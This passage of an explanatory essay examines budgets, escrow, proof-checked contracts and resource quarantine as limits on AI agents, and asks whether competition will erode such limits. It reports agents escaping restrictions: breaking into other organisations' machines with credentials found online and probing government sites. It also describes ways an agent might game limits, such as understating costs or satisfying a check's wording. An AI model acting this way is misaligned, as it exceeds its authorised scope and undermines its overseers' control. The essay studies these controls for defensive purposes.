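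Suppose the billing agent divides the 500 dollars for code conversion among three helpers, giving each 150 and keeping 50 in reserve. The first helper spends 90 dollars and returns 60, so the reserve grows to 110. The second has the hardest programs and needs 230 dollars, so it takes the extra 80 from the reserve. If the third uses 130, the conversion costs 450 dollars in all. With fixed shares and no reserve, the second helper would have stopped at 150 dollars while the other two left 80 dollars unspent.

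The accounting has to be exact. An early version of *Concordat* let an agent increase its own allowance by giving a helper a negative amount. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a payment system for agents that deducts each helper's limit from the parent's remaining budget and also counts every payment against the parent. The system has software tests, but no published measurements of how well it blocks unauthorised payments.

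Ye and Tan tested their scheme on 50 research topics. One agent gathered information with up to six web searches, another analysed it, and a third wrote a report. The three agents shared a budget of 100,000 tokens. The trials recorded no violations, which mainly confirms that the software rejects a division of the budget that doesn't add up. Agents could still exceed their shares, and one trial had an overshoot of 16,000 tokens, slightly more than a 15 percent reserve on the total would have covered.

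AI judges' scores for the reports varied less with the limits, with a standard deviation of 1.75 compared with 9.07 without them. One disastrous run without limits caused much of the difference. Excluding that run, the variance was only 1.4 times as high without the limits as with them, which could be due to chance.

In another experiment, agents drafted messages for 24 urgent crises. Agents with a quality target and a limit on revisions used 23 percent fewer tokens, with no clear difference in quality. In a third experiment, an agent worked on 50 logic puzzles under different limits on time and reasoning.

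| Time limit | Reasoning allowed | Correct | Ran out of time | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | None | 70% | 26% | 0 |
| 60 seconds | Low | 76% | 14% | 718 |
| 90 seconds | Medium | 86% | 10% | 1,519 |

Ye and Tan present this as a trade-off between quality and resources. But if they counted timed-out runs as wrong, the agent was right in 95, 88 and 96 percent of the runs it finished, so the shorter deadline probably accounts for most of the lost accuracy. That fits the concern that limits harm honest work by cutting it off, though a puzzle with a 90-second limit is a poor guide to a project lasting days.

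### Holding money and access in escrow

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, explain how escrow protects both sides of an ordinary purchase. The seller can't collect the payment before delivering, and the buyer can't withdraw it without a valid reason.

A company can use the same arrangement with its own agent. In the billing project, the finance system could hold the 200 dollars for the production switch and release it with the permission to change live records. Until then, a manager couldn't divert the money and the agent couldn't spend it on a slow code conversion, so the agent would be less likely to run out of money after closing the old billing system.

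This commitment distinguishes escrow from milestone release, under which a company can still refuse to fund the next stage after the agent passes a check. Promising the money in advance helps if people on the project need to make plans, such as booking a quiet weekend for the switch, but it is a drawback if the company's needs change.

Escrow for agents is already in commercial use. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes the Agent Commerce Protocol, which agents use to sell services for cryptocurrency. A program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, holds the customer's payment. It pays the seller if the job succeeds, minus fees for the platform and the evaluator who judged the work, and refunds the customer if the job fails or the deadline passes. If evaluators earn their fee only on success, as this description suggests, they have a reason to approve poor work. Every job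 also settles through the same program, so a flaw in it could affect all of them.

### Who judges the condition

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose replacing the evaluator with a mathematical proof wherever possible. The agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which holds the money and any sensitive documents. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action complies with the contract, and a small program checks the proof. Because a false claim has no valid proof, the check works even if the agent is dishonest.

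In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The Airlock holds the family's passport and a fee of 300 euros. The agent may commit up to 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. Once the agent proves that it has made the bookings and that the consulate has granted the visa, it can collect the fee without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

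No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the two sides choose an AI model and a prompt in advance and accept the model's ratings as true. In the example, the model gives the agent's preferred hotel a 5. The agent asks again, but the Airlock returns the recorded rating. This prevents the agent from repeating the question until it gets a better rating, but it also makes a mistaken rating permanent.

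Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's rules hold whatever the agent does, as long as the Airlock works and the descriptions of its tools are accurate. The travel session is an illustration, so it doesn't show how often honest agents would fail to find a proof. The researchers also acknowledge that enforcement can't repair a contract that says the wrong thing. In the billing project, "every test invoice matches" would be easy to express formally, but it would be much harder to write a program that judges whether a mismatch improves on an old error.

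People may still have to settle disputes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends naming arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods in advance for valuable agreements, but notes that these remedies work only at human speed. Deadlines also need care, because an escrow that ended automatically during the billing project's production switch could leave the old system closed, just as an expired credential could.

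### Losses and idle resources

Escrow gives little protection once an agent has the means to do damage. Hua and colleagues separate jobs in which the customer risks only the fee, such as preparing slides, from jobs in which the agent needs money or authority before anyone can check the result. They consider escrow insufficient for the second kind and propose adding an underwriter, who charges a premium, promises compensation for specified failures, and may require the agent's provider to put up collateral.

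The production switch carries this second kind of risk, because the agent has to change live records before anyone can see whether it changed them correctly. Compensation could pay for the repairs but wouldn't take back incorrect invoices that had already been sent, so the company would still need to limit how many records the agent can change between checks.

Committed resources also sit idle. Suppose the company with 110 projects ran them all at once and put 4,000 dollars in escrow for each, an amount that would cover any of 99 of its 100 sound projects. It would tie up 440,000 dollars for work that costs about 131,000. Keeping 200 dollars idle for two weeks costs almost nothing, but reserving computers would be expensive because nobody else could use them. A company can reduce this waste by reserving only what a critical stage needs.

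### Quarantine for acquired resources

Withholding a permission does little if the agent can get an equivalent one elsewhere, as the Hugging Face agents did with credentials they found on the internet. A spending cap may not help either, because some resources are free. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes locking up any resource an agent acquires until a program has checked what that resource can do.

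In one example, an agent is allowed to spend 20 dollars on an isolated computer with read-only access. The payment is valid and the provider delivers, but the computer comes with an administrator credential and access to the wider network. In another, an agent enrols four free helper agents under different names when it is allowed only one. Budget tracking can also go wrong after a refund, which restores the money while the credential that the agent bought keeps working.

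Their system handles each acquisition in six steps:

1. It checks that the agent may request this type of resource.
2. It reserves the money or other resources required.
3. It sends the order to the provider.
4. It puts the result in a vault the agent can't open.
5. It asks the provider what the resource can actually do.
6. It checks those abilities together with everything the agent already holds. If the combination is acceptable, the agent gets indirect access, and the system checks each later use.

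Zhu and Wang tested this design on 60 scripted cases involving paid services, usage quotas, computing environments, credentials and helper agents. It accepted all 20 harmless acquisitions and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a test with real containers (isolated environments for running programs), all ten permitted containers started and none of the ten forbidden ones did. In a more complete test, parts of two real coding agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, sent the requests. Both permitted attempts succeeded, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised start.

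No language model chose the actions in these tests, and Zhu and Wang wrote both the rules and the cases. The results show that their software follows its rules, but not that it would contain an agent looking for a way around them. The checks also work only if every acquisition passes through the vault. An agent with direct internet access, which the Hugging Face agents had, could use a credential it found there unchecked.

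How much the checks delay honest work depends on how much providers disclose. Zhu and Wang looked for 39 items of information in each of 32 parts of public agent protocols and tests. None of the 32 supplied everything needed to approve a resource, and 1,230 of the 1,248 entries were missing. If the billing agent rented a test server and the provider didn't report the server's network access, the server would stay locked until someone supplied the information. The checks themselves take a median of about two milliseconds per case, not counting storage, network delays and the provider's own work.

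### The three remedies on the billing project

The table applies each remedy separately to the billing project, using illustrative figures. With extensions, the agent starts with a hard cap of 1,000 dollars and asks for more. With milestone release, programs check the map and the converted code, and a person reviews the rehearsal. With escrow, the agent can spend 1,000 dollars, and the company's systems hold the last 200 dollars and the permission to change live records until a program finds that the invoices match. In every case, the agent pauses when it runs out of money.

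| | Extensions | Milestone release | Escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working state kept | All, if the provider stores the paused session until the reviewer answers | All, under the same condition, but an overrun can stop a stage halfway | All, under the same condition, and earlier overruns can't use up the money for the switch |
| Human time | 45 minutes per request | 45 minutes for the rehearsal, plus any overruns | One or two hours to write the condition, plus any disputes or overruns |
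| Delay | About 15 hours per request at a random time | Minutes for a program's check, about 15 hours for a person's | Minutes if a program judges the condition, possibly days if people dispute it |
| Largest loss in running costs | 1,000 dollars plus every extension granted | 500 dollars if each stage's check catches its faults, 1,200 if none does | 1,000 dollars before the condition is met, 1,200 in all |
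| Way of being gamed | Understate the cost, then ask for more when stopping would waste the work | Satisfy the check without doing the job | Satisfy the wording of the condition, or influence its judge |

Milestone release limits wasted running costs best, if the checks work. Only extensions can rescue a sound project whose total budget was too small. Escrow is most useful for the production switch, where running out of money or getting access too early would do the most harm.

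The company can combine them. Programs would release the money for code conversion and rehearsal. The last 200 dollars and the permission to change live records would stay in escrow until a reviewer accepted the rehearsal. If the project was over budget by then, the reviewer could consider an extension at the same time, which would avoid a second wait. Reservation works with all of these arrangements, because it only prevents individual requests from exceeding the money the agent has.

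Some combinations of remedies remove the protection that one of them was meant to provide. If a reviewer can release the escrowed money early to cover an overrun in code conversion, the escrow no longer protects the production switch. Unlimited extensions would remove the limit that milestones place on losses. The company could avoid both problems by paying for overruns from a separate fund of, say, 300 dollars, which would cap the project's total running cost at 1,500 dollars.

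## Whether competition will erode strict limits

Limits like those on the billing project take time. Four requests for more money at random hours would add about 61 hours of waiting to 60 hours of work, and a rival that let its agent run freely would finish in half the time. If managers and customers care more about speed than about harm that never happened, strict limits may not last. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

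1. Strict limits reduce what an agent gets done.
2. Buyers notice the reduction.
3. The safety gain is hard to see, and part of it goes to people other than the buyer.
4. Rivals can offer looser limits.
5. Nothing else, such as the law or the fear of a runaway bill, holds the limits in place.
6. Companies therefore loosen their limits or lose business to others that do.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true of the same limit. Most of the public evidence from 2026 concerns limits that companies keep to save money or ration computing capacity, and companies can tighten or loosen those limits for reasons unrelated to safety.

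### Gwern's argument for agents

The classic statement of the competitive pressure is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern. He was responding to a proposal to make AI safe by having it only supply information, while people approve and carry out every action. He calls such a system a tool AI, and calls a system that acts on its own an agent AI. Google Maps is a tool AI because it suggests a route and the driver decides whether to take it.

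Part of his case is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If a person takes up half the time needed to make a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. As the program gets faster, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, so the gain from removing the person grows.

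The same thing would happen to the billing project if the agent got faster but still made four requests:

| Agent's speed | Hours of work | Hours of waiting | Total hours | Total without reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 60 | 61 | 121 | 60 |
| Twice as fast | 30 | 61 | 91 | 30 |
| Ten times as fast | 6 | 61 | 67 | 6 |

The reviews currently make the project twice as long as it would be without them. If the agent worked ten times as fast, they would make it eleven times as long. The company could therefore face much more pressure later to relax a limit that it tolerates now, even if the limit gets no stricter.

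Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an AI learns better when it can choose its own data and decide how much computation to use on each problem. An agent that takes no actions is a tool, so the best agent should always do at least as well as the best tool. A similar argument applies to budgets. An agent without a cap could always stop where the cap would have stopped it, so removing the cap shouldn't make its work worse.

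Gwern's argument depends, as he says, on the agent knowing when to stop, and current agents often don't. In the program-repair tests by Nabi and colleagues, a tight cap saved tokens largely by ending hopeless runs. It also lowered the success rate, so a buyer who cared only about finished repairs would still have preferred the uncapped agent.

The argument applies more strongly to reviews than to budgets. Gwern compares AI that acts with AI that doesn't, but an agent with a $1,500 cap and a two-week mandate acts freely until it reaches either limit. If most sound projects never reach either limit, a rival gains little by removing them.

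He also expects people to become worse at checking as AI improves. He writes that in chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, victories from about 2007 increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing computer could exploit. If people reviewing agents become similarly unreliable, dropping their reviews would reduce safety only slightly. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which suggests that some reviews are already nearly that ineffective.

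Gwern accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks "the pressure will always be there".

### Why bounded work can compete

Drexler's view that AI services can do useful work within bounded time and resources suggests that competition will sometimes favour strict limits. A company that buys a database migration wants it finished by a certain date at a predictable price. A service that costs at most 1,500 dollars may be easier to sell than one that is cheaper on average but has no upper limit. A specialised agent can also be good at one job without having permission to do anything else.

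This works because a spending cap protects the buyer, who pays the bill. The premise about invisible gains is therefore wrong for runaway loops, but it is much more plausible when the harm falls on outsiders. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran the test, but the agents broke into another company's machines.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a review before the production switch costs the billing company 100 dollars in time and delay, and that on average it prevents 40 dollars of losses to the company and 160 dollars of losses to its customers. The review leaves the company and its customers 100 dollars better off overall, but the company alone would save 60 dollars by dropping it. If customers could recover their losses from the company, dropping the review would leave it 100 dollars worse off, so it would keep the review even if no other rule required it.

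### Corporate caps on AI spending

Uber moved quickly from encouraging AI use to limiting it. It ranked its software engineers by how much they used AI tools, and spent its entire 2026 AI budget in about four months. According to Mint's *Uber's AI bill got so high*, the company then capped each employee at $1,500 a month for each coding tool, with approval required to go higher. Employees who reach the cap on one tool can switch to another, which is the same gap left by a cap on each run of an agent, where the work can continue in a new run.

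Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, gave the cap little credit for the fall in costs that followed. He wrote in August that costs had fallen "Not because we've restricted access" but because Uber had treated efficiency as an engineering problem (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) reports that weekly agent requests had grown to 9.4 times their February level, while total AI spending had stayed stable since April.

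Uber sends simpler tasks to cheaper models and shows engineers what each session is costing. It also keeps recently read text in the cache for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often leave a session idle for more than five minutes. It caps interactive sessions at 400,000 tokens, although some of its models accept a million. The cap reduces the text a model rereads at each step by up to 60 percent in sessions that would otherwise reach a million tokens.

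These figures are weak evidence against the premise that limits must reduce output. They come from Uber, which introduced several changes at about the same time, so we can't tell what effect the caps had by themselves. Requests are also a poor measure of useful work. In May, Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect the company's AI usage with more useful features for customers.

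Gurman, in *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending*, reports from unnamed sources that Apple cut the daily AI spending cap for some engineers from 300 to 200 dollars and may go as low as 100 for some teams. Some employees told him that few people had been using the full 300 dollars, so the cut may have stopped very little work. Digiday calls Apple's limit a hard cap, but employees who need more can ask senior leaders for an exemption. If the billing project were at Apple, its manager could ask for one to try to avoid the 70-hour delay that a 200-dollar daily cap would cause.

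Accenture makes exceptions to its spending limit automatic. Infobae's *Apple recorta el gasto en IA de sus ingenieros* (2026) relays a report that the firm cut its central allowance for Claude to 29 dollars per employee a month and charges anything above that to individual projects or teams. The allowance would pay for less than an hour and a half of the billing agent's work, but the agent could still do the other 58 hours if the project's own budget covered them.

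Advertising agencies are similarly flexible about their caps. Digiday reports that Roast gives employees larger allowances in busy periods, and the chief executive of Brainlabs calls its spending tiers "checkpoints" rather than caps. At the software company Domino Data Lab, managers set each employee's budget by the value they expect that person to add. They also built what its security chief calls a "self-approval mechanism", according to IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*.

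At all these companies, someone can lift the cap if they decide the work is worth the money. That is sensible for controlling costs but a poor rule for safety. The production switch is the most valuable stage of the billing project, because it delivers the new system, and also the most dangerous. A manager who asks only whether the work will pay for itself would lift the cap when a safety limit should be strictest.

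Cost control may even reduce safety. Eric Syphard of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton told IT Brew that several customers had spent more on agents that monitor other agents, and on storing the resulting data, than on the original application. A manager under pressure to save money might cut the monitoring first. Other savings can also help safety. The finance software company Ramp bars its staff from using the most powerful models for certain tasks that repeat overnight, such as preparing a daily news briefing. This rule also reduces the time those models run unattended.

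Competition can also loosen a dollar cap without anyone changing it, by lowering token prices. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told IT Brew that competition between the large model companies is the main force pushing those prices down. Rogelberg cites figures from the consulting firm Bain showing that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens consumed grew by 450 percent, which implies that spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level. If the billing agent's hourly price halved, a 1,200-dollar cap would let it run for 120 hours instead of 60. The cap would still protect the company from a large bill, but a faulty agent would have twice as long to do damage. A cap on running hours or changed records wouldn't have this problem, although a faster agent could still do more in each hour.

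A company that already tracks its agents' spending and can cut them off to control costs needs little more to enforce a safety limit. But it still has to commit to enforcing that limit when a profitable project reaches it.

### Allowances from AI providers

AI providers compete more directly on limits, because customers can compare what they get for a monthly fee. ChatGPT subscriptions include an allowance for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and for ChatGPT Work, which carries out longer assignments. Constantin (2026), in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*, reported on 29 September that OpenAI would halve the usage included in Pro 200, its 200-dollar monthly plan, from 30 October. According to Clubic's *OpenAI renonce à réduire l’usage de ChatGPT Pro*, the allowance would fall from 20 times that of the cheaper Plus plan to 10 times. OpenAI had also suspended new sign-ups for Pro 200 from 10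 September, which suggests that it was short of computing capacity.

OpenAI cancelled the cut on 29 October. Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI product executive, announced that the company was doubling the limits on all its Pro plans and had heard users' "kind feedback" about Pro 200 (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*).

Only some subscribers got the increase. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, the 100-dollar and 500-dollar plans now include twice their previous allowance. Pro 200 had two existing allowances, and OpenAI doubled only the lower one to match the higher, so subscribers who already had the higher allowance got no increase. Plus subscribers got none either.

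The episode is good evidence that buyers notice limits, at least when a provider announces a cut a month ahead. It is weaker evidence that competition forced the change, because Sottiaux credited feedback and didn't mention rivals. Complaints do matter more, though, when subscribers can switch to another provider.

It is also weak evidence about safety limits, because these allowances were never a safeguard against harmful agents. Customers who use up their allowance can buy credits to keep using Codex and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI also gives its "dots", personal agents that run in the background, a separate, extended allowance for now. If safety were the aim, agents that run unattended for long periods would be a natural place for strict limits.

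Providers have also tightened limits since then. TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'* describes a plan to put ChatGPT and Codex under one shared allowance whose size OpenAI hasn't disclosed. In November, OpenAI told Codex users by email that it had been undercounting the usage from some requests, so they would now reach their limits sooner at the same price. Gupta's *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* (2026) notes that the email gave no figures. Customers can't easily compare providers on limits they can't measure, so providers face less pressure to loosen them.

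A rival may also be unable to afford looser limits. Under30CEO, citing another outlet, reports that users of an agent called Grok Bot lost their weekly allowance overnight on 1 November. When users asked Elon Musk to reset it, he said the agent cost too much to run for the revenue it brought in. A staff member at Cursor, whose forum carried many of the complaints, called the jump in the usage meter a fault, so it may not have been a deliberate cut. Either way, when a provider charges a flat fee, an agent that runs for hours can easily use more computing than its owner has paid for, which gives the provider a reason to limit it however generous its competitors are.

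### Anthropic's pause pledge and the 2026 pauses

The clearest case of competition weakening a safety commitment involves model development, not agent budgets. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing powerful models, that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

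That change closely matches the argument that competition will erode strict limits. A pause has an obvious disadvantage for the company, much of its benefit goes to people outside the company, and rivals can carry on. Anthropic made the limit depend on how far behind those rivals were.

Yet both companies paused some of their work later in the year. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped part of its training of new models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. It later announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

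OpenAI went further in September, pausing all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after agents had again got around its internet restrictions. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), reports that the company said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

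So competition didn't stop either company from accepting a costly delay. But both delays came after harm that the public could see, when carrying on would also have been costly, and each company chose what to stop and when to restart. The pledge that Anthropic gave up was supposed to apply before anything had gone wrong. Budgets and expiry dates are also meant to apply before anything goes wrong, so the abandoned pledge is the more worrying precedent for them.

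OpenAI's September pause seems to have affected its products only briefly. Gupta reports that by late November, Codex customers were using GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model OpenAI had shelved. That may mean the new safeguards worked, but it doesn't show how strict OpenAI's test for resuming was, or whether pressure to release a new model influenced the decision.

Agreement among competitors would remove the advantage of loosening limits first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Either company can admit evaluators without the other's agreement, but slowing down alone is harder, as one would expect if competition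 erodes strict limits.

### Law, insurance and standards

Competition can't erode a limit that every competitor has to keep. Speed matters greatly in stock trading, and Gwern argues that no profitable trading firm can keep many people in the loop. His example is Knight Capital, whose software caused enormous losses in 2012 before people could stop it. But the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market and block any that exceed preset credit or capital limits, so a broker can't legally attract customers by dropping the check. The rule was already in force when Knight's software failed, which shows that a legal duty doesn't guarantee that a company's controls work.

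The main measures so far contain no close equivalent for AI agents. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must design them so that a person can intervene and stop them safely. The Act doesn't require a budget or an end date, and a way to stop an agent helps only if somebody notices the problem and uses it. A database migration would probably fall outside the high-risk categories, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

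President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it includes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could include agent budgets in its internal controls, and an auditor might then ask whether it enforces them. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

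Technical standards do more to limit how long credentials last than how long projects run. OAuth lets a service give each credential an expiry time of any length it chooses, but doesn't require the project to have an end date.

Insurance could encourage companies to prevent harm to outsiders. The underwriter that Hua and colleagues propose would have to pay for specified failures, so it would have a reason to charge less for an agent with a cap on live changes and an end date. In the invented example of a review before the production switch, the company would keep paying 100 dollars for the review if the review lowered its premium by more than 60 dollars. But the underwriter would need to know how much harm the review prevents, and nobody has yet measured how much harm budgets or expiry dates prevent.

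### Signs of erosion

Changes to default limits would be some of the best evidence of whether competition is eroding them, because many customers never alter the defaults. Researchers could track the standard length of an agent's mandate, the number of live records it may change between checks, and whether a new session starts with a cap. Anthropic's session budgets are optional, so there is no default cap to loosen, and researchers would have to look at how many developers set one and how high.

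A looser default isn't always less safe, and a drop in human approvals doesn't necessarily mean that protection has eroded. When Anthropic made automated checks the default in Claude Code, people approved fewer of the agent's actions themselves, but in Anthropic's own test, the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

The formula for the best length of a permission helps distinguish erosion from reasonable adjustment. If problems become four times as rare, the best length doubles. A company that doubles the length of its permissions should therefore be able to show a fourfold improvement in reliability, or an equally large change in the cost of a renewal or the hourly damage.

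Competition can lengthen the term by making each renewal cost more. In the billing project, each renewal meant 15 hours of waiting, and the best term was 31.6 hours when delay cost 16 dollars an hour. If a faster rival raises that to 64 dollars an hour in lost business, each renewal costs 1,020 dollars instead of 300, and the best term rises to about 58 hours, almost the whole project, although the agent is no safer. If the damage estimate also leaves out harm to customers, 58 hours is too long once everyone affected is counted.

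Records of exemptions would help show which of these is happening. If a company approves more exemptions each year for the same kinds of work, and incidents haven't become rarer, its limits are probably eroding even though the written policy hasn't changed. An exemption approved because "a competitor will finish first" is also stronger evidence of erosion than one approved because "the last 40 projects passed an independent check".

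A more convincing test would compare similar companies before and after a major rival loosens its limits. If the rival's most direct competitors then loosen their limits more than the other companies do, and their agents haven't become more reliable, competition is the likely cause. Researchers would need to compare spending limits separately from limits on running time, live changes and access, because a fall in token prices could change spending limits at the same time.
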